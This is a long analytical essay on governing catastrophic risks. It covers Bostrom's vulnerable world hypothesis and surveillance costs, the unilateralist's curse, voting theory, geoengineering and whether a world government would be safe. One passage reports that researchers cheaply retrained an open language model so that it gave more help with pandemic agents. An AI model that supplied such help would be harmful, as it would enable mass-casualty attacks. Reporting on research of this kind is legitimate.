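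Type 0 is an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a bomb called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. If the scientists had been wrong about the atmosphere instead, everyone would have died. Bostrom doesn't regard even that scenario as a pure accident, because leaders who feared a German bomb might have gone ahead despite a known 1 per cent risk, and better coordination could have prevented that. His example of a pure accident is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter called strange matter, although every responsible person had judged it safe. Perfectly coordinated governments would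 have approved the experiment too, so neither kind of power is a remedy. A global authority would become useful only after a more careful study had found the danger, because it could then stop others from going ahead.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective preventive policing could look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer system. Software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose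 the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers what else people could do with such a system.

He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so monitoring them would have cost about $1.08 trillion that year. That is 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. His figure is therefore right at purchasing-power parity but slightly too low at market rates. Purchasing-power parity is reasonable for the wages of local officers, but less so for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere.

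The difference matters little, since a government that would pay 0.8 per cent to prevent the end of civilisation would presumably pay 1.2. The $140 figure is a bigger weakness, because it is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate. It also depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a day, and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the system would need about 160 million officers working eight-hour shifts every day. At one false alarm per person every ten years, it would need about 44,000.

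### Building the power before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build all this after someone finds a black ball. Everyone knew about the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved over ten trillion dollars, yet decades of negotiation led to only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build and make reliable, but the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. In a bad case, Bostrom thinks, governments would have hours or days to act.

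He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever comes to power later could switch it on. Technical design might reduce the danger. For instance, the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates, and could show each official only the information needed for the case at hand. Nielsen hopes for a similar system, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", that would detect catastrophic plots while giving very strong guarantees of liberty. Neither Nielsen nor Bostrom has a worked-out design.

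Under Bostrom's argument, global power could come from one superpower becoming so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that the capacity needn't work by "fully legitimate means". The dominant state's order could prevent devastation even if the state had no right to give it, or if the rest of the world didn't believe it had that right. But the path to dominance could be dangerous, because if a state seemed to be on its way there, its rivals would have a reason to attack while they still could, which is a Type-2a problem.

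For all this, Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon or a world government. He says that the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of such powers, that the reason is as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he has left the reasons against them almost entirely out of account. A rough inequality shows what he leaves open. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, s the share of the danger that the new powers would remove beyond what milder measures could, and D the harm from devastation. Let q be the probability that the powers themselves lead to a catastrophe, T the harm from that catastrophe, and C their everyday cost in money and freedom. Building them is worthwhile only if

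p × s × D > q × T + C.

If p is 20 per cent, s is a half, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the powers are worth having only if the risk they create is below 10 per cent, even if C is zero. Most objections to Bostrom's argument are that p or s is smaller than he thinks, or that q is larger.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper. Many people in technology were saying that guns, germs, hacking and so on let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see anyone produce a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. It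 rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon come out about level, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. (A reader objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build.)

This is a good answer to people who claim a trend, but a black ball could come after centuries without one. Humanity's record so far can't settle the matter either. If N inventions have caused no devastation, and the chance is the same for each, standard statistics put that chance below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. The record is therefore compatible with no chance at all, but also with a chance of about 3/N, which would make the probability of at least one disaster among the next N inventions 1 − (1 − 3/N)ᴺ, or about 95 per cent.

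Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, at enormous expense. He says that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly brought world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. This directly contradicts Kelly and Sandberg, but like them, Nielsen offers a judgement rather than a data series.

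The best-documented case of a group that tried to bring about the apocalypse supports both sides of the argument. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites a historian who says police found the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. So the apocalyptic residual exists and can be rich and educated, but Aum lacked the skill to kill as many people as it wanted to. Nielsen fears that advanced AI will supply that skill. He reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, past failures are a poor guide to future attacks, because they reflect a shortage of skill that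 may not last.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios, and no data would remove this worry. He suspects that such scenarios lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Other extreme scenarios, in which governance goes wrong, are about as hard to assess, and he sees no good way to weigh one set against the other.

### Defences and bottlenecks

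Controlling the materials a dangerous technology requires may also stop it, and is much less intrusive than watching billions of people. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published this, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen thinks this may be because governments still control fissile material fairly well.

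Nielsen's other model is fire safety. Societies manage fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by making matches safe or following everyone who buys a box. In 2014 the United States spent over $300 billion on this, or more than $900 per person, several times the price of Bostrom's Panopticon. Nielsen suggests that people could protect buildings against germs similarly. He notes, half-jokingly, that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco.

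Bostrom can reply that a technology was never a black ball if guards can lock up an essential ingredient or a defence arrives in time. Easy nukes are frightening because they need only glass and metal, which are everywhere. This reply is correct, but it makes the hypothesis partly a matter of definition, and no one knows how many dangerous technologies will have a bottleneck like plutonium. Bostrom recommends starting with bottlenecks, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, but he warns that each such measure covers a limited set of threats.

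Defences also have to be ready in time, and Nielsen is more pessimistic about this than his fire analogy suggests. He argues that markets supply too little protection because it is largely a public good, and that society-wide defences like a fire code develop only as fast as institutions can act, while AI could make discoveries much faster.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random, whereas technologies develop from one another in ways that experts can map. With a good enough map, governments could steer away from black balls and would have less need to watch everyone. Something like this has already happened with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them saw the danger, described it in *Science*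 and publicly gave up the work. The case is encouraging, and no central authority forced them to stop, but mirror bacteria are very hard to make. For an easy black ball, publishing a map would have the same drawback as Szilard's explanation to his colleagues, because the apocalyptic residual could use it to find the technology.

### Governments as a source of catastrophe

Strong governments may be one of the main causes of catastrophe. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and the government that caused it had nothing like a Panopticon. Bostrom acknowledges that the bloodiest wars between states relied on things modern states do well, such as taxation, conscription and propaganda. Neither the famine nor these wars reached his threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. The famine killed around 1 per cent, but that is far more than any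 small group has killed. On the historical record alone, it would be odd to greatly strengthen every state to guard against groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

An authority with the power to prevent a catastrophe may also lack the will to do so. Bostrom writes that under effective global governance the solution to a Type-2a vulnerability "becomes trivial", because the authority forbids states to use the technology destructively. This holds only if the people in charge want to forbid it. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels that they have the power to tax. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the nuclear chain reaction, the government responded by building the bomb.

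Ćirković adds that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop, because oppression turns some of its victims against humanity. Creeping totalitarianism would create more people willing to destroy everything, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy, but the mechanism is believable. If even a small part of the residual comes from oppression, a Panopticon run by every existing government, including dictatorships, would probably enlarge it.

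Bostrom replies that refusing to build such a system may not prevent one. After the loss of a few cities, frightened governments would probably build one in a hurry, with fewer safeguards, and a careful project started in calmer times might avoid that. He may be right, but the careful project could also leave the cameras in place for the next government to misuse.

These objections apply much more strongly to preventive policing than to global governance. Inspectors can help stop a Type-2a catastrophe by watching a handful of states and their weapons, without watching private citizens. That power would be far less useful to a tyrant, although there is a separate danger that someone might capture a world authority strong enough to overrule the great powers. Such limited surveillance would not be enough to prevent a Type-1 catastrophe unless the technology had a bottleneck. If one person could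 kill billions with household materials, civilisation would have to watch everyone or rely on luck. So far, there is no evidence that such a technology is possible.

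## How the number of decision-makers changes the mistakes made

People who want only to help can still cause a catastrophe by misjudging a risk. How often this happens depends partly on how good their judgement is and on how many of them can go ahead alone or stop the others. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) analyses the simplest case, in which two judges consider a series of projects and can't tell for certain which are good.

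Each judge approves a given project with probability p, independently of the other. In a hierarchy both judges must approve, so a project passes with probability p². In a polyarchy either judge can approve a project alone, so it fails only if both reject it. It therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

If each judge approves 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, a hierarchy passes 64 per cent of the good projects and 4 per cent of the bad. A polyarchy passes 96 per cent of the good projects and 36 per cent of the bad. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones, even though the judges are equally capable in both.

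Which structure does better depends on the projects and on how strict the judges are. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy then does better if the judges' approval rates for good and bad projects add up to less than 1, because strict judges reject many good projects and a second chance gets some of them approved. If the rates add up to more than 1, the judges are lenient and a hierarchy does better, because a second check is then more useful. If judges approve 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, the two structures do equally well. But if a bad project does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, and we count the good one's gain as 1, the average result with these judges for one project of each kind is 0.64 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.24 in a hierarchy and 0.96 − 10 × 0.36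 = −2.64 in a polyarchy.

Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. They had economies in mind and assumed that judges are more likely to reject worse projects. If each judge approves a given kind of project with probability p, a polyarchy passes 2p(1 − p) more of those projects than a hierarchy does. This difference is close to zero for projects so bad that almost every judge rejects them. The assumption is reasonable for most investments, but not for a technology whose danger nobody has recognised yet.

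### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extended the problem to any number of actors, each able to carry out an initiative alone. All of them want the common good. Each actor estimates the initiative's true value, V, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, an actor correctly holds back when its error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

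P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Take V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, which gives these results:

| Actors able to go ahead alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50 per cent with four actors. It falls just short with four and passes with five.)

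The group in this model is reckless because only the most optimistic estimate counts, even though nobody is selfish and nobody's estimate is biased. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

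### When anyone can say no

The same arithmetic applies when any one of N actors can block an initiative, except that the mistake is now blocking a good one. If V is +1, each actor has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the initiative harmful. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr has to stay.

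A single state can block a treaty that comes into force only when all twenty signatories ratify it, as in Baldr's case. If the treaty's value is +1, at least one state will refuse 96.8 per cent of the time, even though the treaty is good and every state is trying to do the right thing. Likewise, at least one of the five permanent members of the Security Council would veto a resolution of this value 57.8 per cent of the time, even if all five judged it honestly. Real vetoes often follow national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that governments tend to defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks.

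Requiring fewer ratifications makes a treaty much less likely to fail. If fifteen of the twenty states are enough, the same treaty fails only 8.4 per cent of the time. The Montreal Protocol had a rule of this kind. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a lower threshold does little good if the state with the dangerous weapon stays out.

### Majorities

A majority vote can reduce both kinds of error at once. The next table gives the results for five independent judges, using the same values of −1 for a bad initiative and +1 for a good one.

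| Approvals needed | Bad initiative goes ahead | Good initiative fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

One judge alone would make either mistake 15.9 per cent of the time, about five times as often as a three-of-five majority. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as odd-numbered groups grow, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

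But majority rule is not always best. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) found that a committee should require more agreement when bad projects are more common or more harmful. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains that the best rule requires the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth doing on average. For the five judges in the table, each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 5.3 (0.841 ÷ 0.159), and each rejection divides them by 5.3. If good and bad projects are equally common, the odds that a project is good are 5.3 to 1 after three approvals and two rejections, 149 to 1 after four approvals and one rejection, and about 4,200 to 1 after five approvals.

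A simple majority is therefore enough if a bad project does less than 5.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the ratio is between 5.3 and 149, the committee should require four approvals, and above that it should require all five. If the ratio is more than about 4,200, it should reject every project, even one that all five judges approve. This is a strong argument for giving several parties a veto over actions that could cause a catastrophe, and also an argument against giving them one over protective measures, where a wrong refusal may do more harm than a wrong approval.

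Vetoes may protect less well than these figures suggest, because people take account of how others vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that can convict only unanimously. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who believes the defendant is innocent may therefore reason that all the others must know something, and vote to convict as well (Feddersen, in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*). If several jurors do this, they can convict someone they privately think innocent, and a larger jury can make this more likely. This result comes from a model, not real trials, and depends on jurors reasoning very carefully about one another. Still, a government could plausibly approve a plan without much scrutiny because nineteen others already have.

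### Errors that everyone shares

Condorcet's result depends on independent votes, but real votes are seldom independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't make votes independent, because voters still read the same reports and learn the same methods. If the reports are misleading, many voters will make the same mistake. A vote among the scientists who planned the Castle Bravo test would probably not have helped, because they shared a wrong assumption about lithium.

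If five judges always make the same error, the majority is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge. If they share an error half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority is wrong 9.5 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. A majority of any size can be no more reliable than the evidence the voters share. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even a million voters will be wrong in about one case out of ten.

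Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. The chance that at least one of twenty states carries out the bad initiative is 96.8 per cent if their errors are independent, but 15.9 per cent if they all make the same error. Varied opinions therefore make a vote more reliable but increase the danger of letting everyone act alone.

One standard argument for dispersing power is that it spreads the risk of bad leadership. Sah compares a society's leaders to investment managers who share out its wealth. With fewer managers, the average return is the same but the results are more volatile, because one person's mistakes affect more of the money. Replacing one manager with 25 independent ones would cut the spread of results (the standard deviation) to a fifth. Sah adds that volatility is especially harmful if a bad period does lasting damage, and the worst case would be an irreversible error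 by a central authority.

Sah's evidence is the record of developing countries in the four decades before 1991. Most had highly centralised governments, and a few, such as South Korea and Singapore, did very well, while the great majority did badly. The wide spread fits the theory, but volatility alone would produce as many successes as failures, so the poor average needs some other explanation.

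The comparison with investment managers also assumes that each manager's mistakes affect only part of the wealth. Most economic policy fits this assumption, but one state's mistake with the atmosphere or an engineered virus affects everyone. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of states deciding independently.

### One state cools the planet

Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could carry out solar geoengineering alone. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and global temperatures fall by almost 1 °C. The cost would not stop a determined government. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate of about $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century.

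The figure of 96.8 per cent holds for V = −1 and is not a forecast of whether this will happen. With twenty actors, the chance falls to 36.9 per cent for V = −2 and 2.7 per cent for V = −3, because greater harm is more obvious. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is no larger than the uncertainty about it. A catastrophic project can meet this condition, but only if experts disagree very widely about its effects. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that they often will when the danger is a small chance of an extreme disaster, because there are few data and the estimates depend on whose model one uses.

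Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the curse. It seems very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project against the whole world's objections, because powerful states would insist on negotiating first. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to catch those side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for extreme risks, badly regulated industries and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. Solar geoengineering is a new technology with no regulator, so his reassurance applies to it less well than his example of the city suggests.

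States may also disagree because they want different things. A country with failing harvests could want much more cooling than a cold one, even if both had perfect information. Weitzman calls this a free-driver problem. Because cooling is cheap, the state that wants the most sets the level for everybody. Suppose that twenty equally populous states want different amounts of cooling, from 0.1 °C to 2 °C in steps of 0.1. If any of them can act alone, the world gets 2 °C, although nineteen of them want less.

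Weitzman proposes a vote, weighted by population, in which more cooling needs three-quarters of the votes and less cooling needs only a quarter. In the example, the states would settle on 0.5 or 0.6 °C of cooling. He proves that this rule minimises the total loss if everyone considers a degree too much to be three times as bad as a degree too little, a ratio he chose somewhat arbitrarily. He calls the proposal almost surely naive, because there are very few precedents for international votes that bind the losers. A state that would prefer 2 °C of cooling would have to accept the result or be forced to comply.

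### Lifting the curse

If actors disagree only because they have made different errors, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that they first share what they know. But the actors may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing information can also be dangerous, as when scientists have to decide whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

Actors who can't talk to one another can still be more cautious. Sensible bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than their own estimate, and a state can similarly ask what an initiative is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case in which both the true values and the errors in actors' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If there are two actors, each should act only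 if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, the threshold rises to 1. With four actors, using this threshold reduces the chance that someone carries out an initiative worth −1 from 49.9 to 8.8 per cent, while the chance that someone carries out one worth +1 falls only from 99.9 to 93.8 per cent. The method requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to be equally careful. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do this calculation in practice.

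Letting someone else decide is simpler. People can follow such a rule without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would reduce the chance of a mistake among twenty actors from 96.8 to 15.9 per cent, because only one person's error would count. A majority vote does better, and laws or customs may already provide a procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They did so until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

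When a risk crosses borders, leaving the decision to national law lets the most permissive country decide for everyone. The result of an international vote depends on who takes part. If only states with the necessary technology can vote, the result may favour using it, because some states without it may have considered it too dangerous to develop. A state that intends to go ahead whatever the result would also have a say over what the others do without accepting any limit on itself.

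### Mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle does badly when they test it against history. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their paper, concedes that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, which it calls "embarrassing for our argumentation".

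A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds more names, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from lost promotions to prison, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to its specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule.

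Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember the unilateral actions that turned out well and forget the more numerous failures. Humanity may also have been lucky, especially if those scientists and inventors were in effect all making the same bet, that new knowledge would be good. Or the curse may have been useful because it partly offset an opposite bias, people's tendency to be too obedient. If humanity was lucky, people should start deferring to the group now. But if the two biases offset each other and people are still too obedient, removing only one could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scientists are much less deferential than they were in Galileo's time, but offer no measurements.

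The examples support the critics less than they seem to. Petrov helped to stop, not start, a process that could have ended in nuclear war, which is a reason to give many people a veto over a launch. Tubman's opponents had different goals from hers, not just a different estimate, and a reader's comment on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg and Galileo. The model of the curse assumes that everyone wants the common good, so it does not justify deferring to those in power when they don't. The 2013 paper also warns that better coordination could strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

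The historical record also contains only mistakes that humanity survived. Other astronomers could have refuted Galileo if he had been wrong, but nobody could recall a virus after releasing it. The record is therefore a good reason to let people publish unpopular theories and expose official lies, but a much weaker reason to let any one state or laboratory do something irreversible to everyone. For such decisions, another reader of the essay suggested the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group making them still needs dissenters, because a vote among people who all think alike is hardly better than one person's opinion.

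## Whether a single world authority would be safe

A vote among states on whether to cool the planet has little effect unless some body can stop the losing side from going ahead anyway. But a body that could stop a great power might also be able to rule it, and no other government could then correct its mistakes. The danger would depend a good deal on what the body controls, and people use "world government" for very different arrangements. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes some scholars who envision a formal world state and others who argue for something much looser.

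### Four kinds of world authority

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state would hold that monopoly for the whole planet and could force countries to cooperate on security. Wendt thinks countries could keep their own armies, which would enforce the world state's decisions under contract, and go on running their own economies and local politics. The world state would not need a single leader either. A completed European Union that covered the whole world would meet his definition.

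In a federation with limited powers, the constitution gives the central body a short list of tasks and leaves everything else to the members. If the list includes control of all armed force, the federation is also a world state. A dominant superpower doesn't need a constitution because nobody can resist it.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the broadest term, "singleton", for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else.

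These categories are hard to apply to a body that controls only nuclear weapons. Suppose that every state hands over its warheads but keeps its other forces, and that the new body may only guard the warheads and inspect for new ones. On paper, this is a federation with one power. It isn't a world state, because national armies could still fight one another without its permission. Its charter doesn't allow it to tax anyone or move a border, so it also seems to fail Bostrom's second test.

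Bostrom's tests for a singleton concern what an authority is able to do, not what it is legally allowed to do. If a world authority keeps nuclear warheads in working order under one command, its director could demand money from countries that cannot retaliate. The demand might fail, because a threat to destroy a city over money is hard to believe and a large country's soldiers might storm the bases first. If the authority dismantles the warheads and keeps only its inspectors, it lacks this leverage and must rely on its members to punish countries that cheat. The same legal mandate could therefore produce something close to a singleton or something far weaker, depending on who commands the weapons and the guards and who pays for them.

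### What one authority could prevent

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. A singleton could also stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) apply this argument to human extinction. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. At that rate, the chance over a thousand years would be 84 per cent. If humanity is to last much longer than that, something has to bring the risk down permanently, and they propose a "world system of governance", which could be anything from a union of sovereign states to a full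 world state.

Jebari and Adler expect a single world authority to make war between great powers less likely and to end the rivalry that makes governments careless in peacetime. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. A government without rivals would have much less reason to run such a programme. It could also spend some of the world's military budget, $2.4 trillion in 2023, on something else. In a pandemic, countries would be less likely to hoard protective equipment and vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. Global institutions might also make asteroid defence safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without them a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction, since a country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

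The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government's stronger incentive to protect people would be enough if the risk is as high as Ord believes. A world government would have a reason to protect all of humanity, while the United States has a reason to protect the 4 per cent who live there, so he estimates that unity would multiply the incentive by about twenty. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit comes from ending the rivalry, not from caring about more people, which is surely true of arms races.

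Their argument has two larger weaknesses. They define a world system of governance partly by its effects, including a significant reduction in the risk of war, so such a system would make war less likely by definition. They need to show that some institution people could actually build would have these effects. They also measure success only by whether humanity avoids extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship that kept everyone alive would count as a success.

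### Is a world state coming anyway?

Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable. If he is right, the sensible question is how to make it safe. His argument starts from weapons. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought individuals need a common ruler because even the weak can kill the strong, but states can manage without one because they are harder to destroy. Nuclear missiles have removed much of that difference. The political scientist Daniel Deudney compares nuclear-age states to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily break.

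Wendt does not think fear alone would unite the world. Nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. None will disarm first unless it trusts the others to follow. He therefore adds a second motive from Hegel. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they will sometimes risk their safety for that recognition.

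Wendt argues that conquered peoples eventually rebel, so a world empire would not last unless it treated its subjects as equals. States that recognise one another's independence still fight limited wars, but as weapons improve, such wars become too damaging, and states learn to settle disputes peacefully and then to defend one another. Any of them could still leave the arrangement, rearm and attack. Wendt concludes that nobody's recognition is secure until a common authority can enforce it. He expects the great powers to accept such an authority last, once weaker countries have more destructive weapons or have joined together to balance them. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

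Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little except death is beyond human choice. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects to all theories in which history moves towards a fixed end, because earlier events limit what can happen later. It is also hard to see what could prove Wendt wrong, since he allows for setbacks and says that steps forward will eventually outweigh them. A century of growing nationalism would fit his theory as well as a century of unification. Humanity also might not survive the wars it is supposed to learn from. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent a century, the risk over a 200-year wait would be 19 per cent.

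Jebari and Adler draw on realists and liberals as well as Wendt. Some realists, who think that states mainly seek security, expected nuclear weapons to force states to unite. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war between them is practically impossible. World trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. Jebari and Adler infer that a world system, if it comes at all, will probably come within a few centuries, but fifty years of trade figures can't support much of a forecast. The realist John Mearsheimer raises a more serious objection, that powerful states use international institutions for their own ends and won't submit to them. Jebari and Adler leave this for liberals to answer. They concentrate on his other claim, that oceans prevent any one country from dominating the world, and reply that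 drones, satellites and nuclear-powered fleets have made oceans less of a barrier.

Confident forecasts about world government have failed before. In 1948 a contributor to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine dismissed a full world government as unrealistic but thought a limited one was "entirely feasible" within a few years.

### Tyranny without rivals

Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace but settled for a voluntary federation with no power to coerce its members. According to Wendt, Kant doubted that anyone could enforce laws over the whole planet or that states would give up their sovereignty, and he feared that a world state would be despotic. Modern technology has made global enforcement more plausible, but it has also made the fear of despotism more serious.

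Wendt replies that a despotic world state would not last, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. He also points out that sovereign states already use force against foreigners without answering to them, which is a kind of despotism too. But his reply on stability is only about the long run, and empires that denied their subjects equality have lasted for centuries. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable forever.

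The economist Bryan Caplan has made the most detailed case that a world government could lead to lasting tyranny. In extracts from his chapter, published by Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China's government began to relax its control after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these regimes were short-lived by accident.

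Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and those who see how foreigners live may lose faith in the system. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries for them to see. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also lists technologies that worry Caplan, including surveillance and longer lives for dictators, and notes that reliable lie detectors could help a regime keep out anyone who isn't a true believer.

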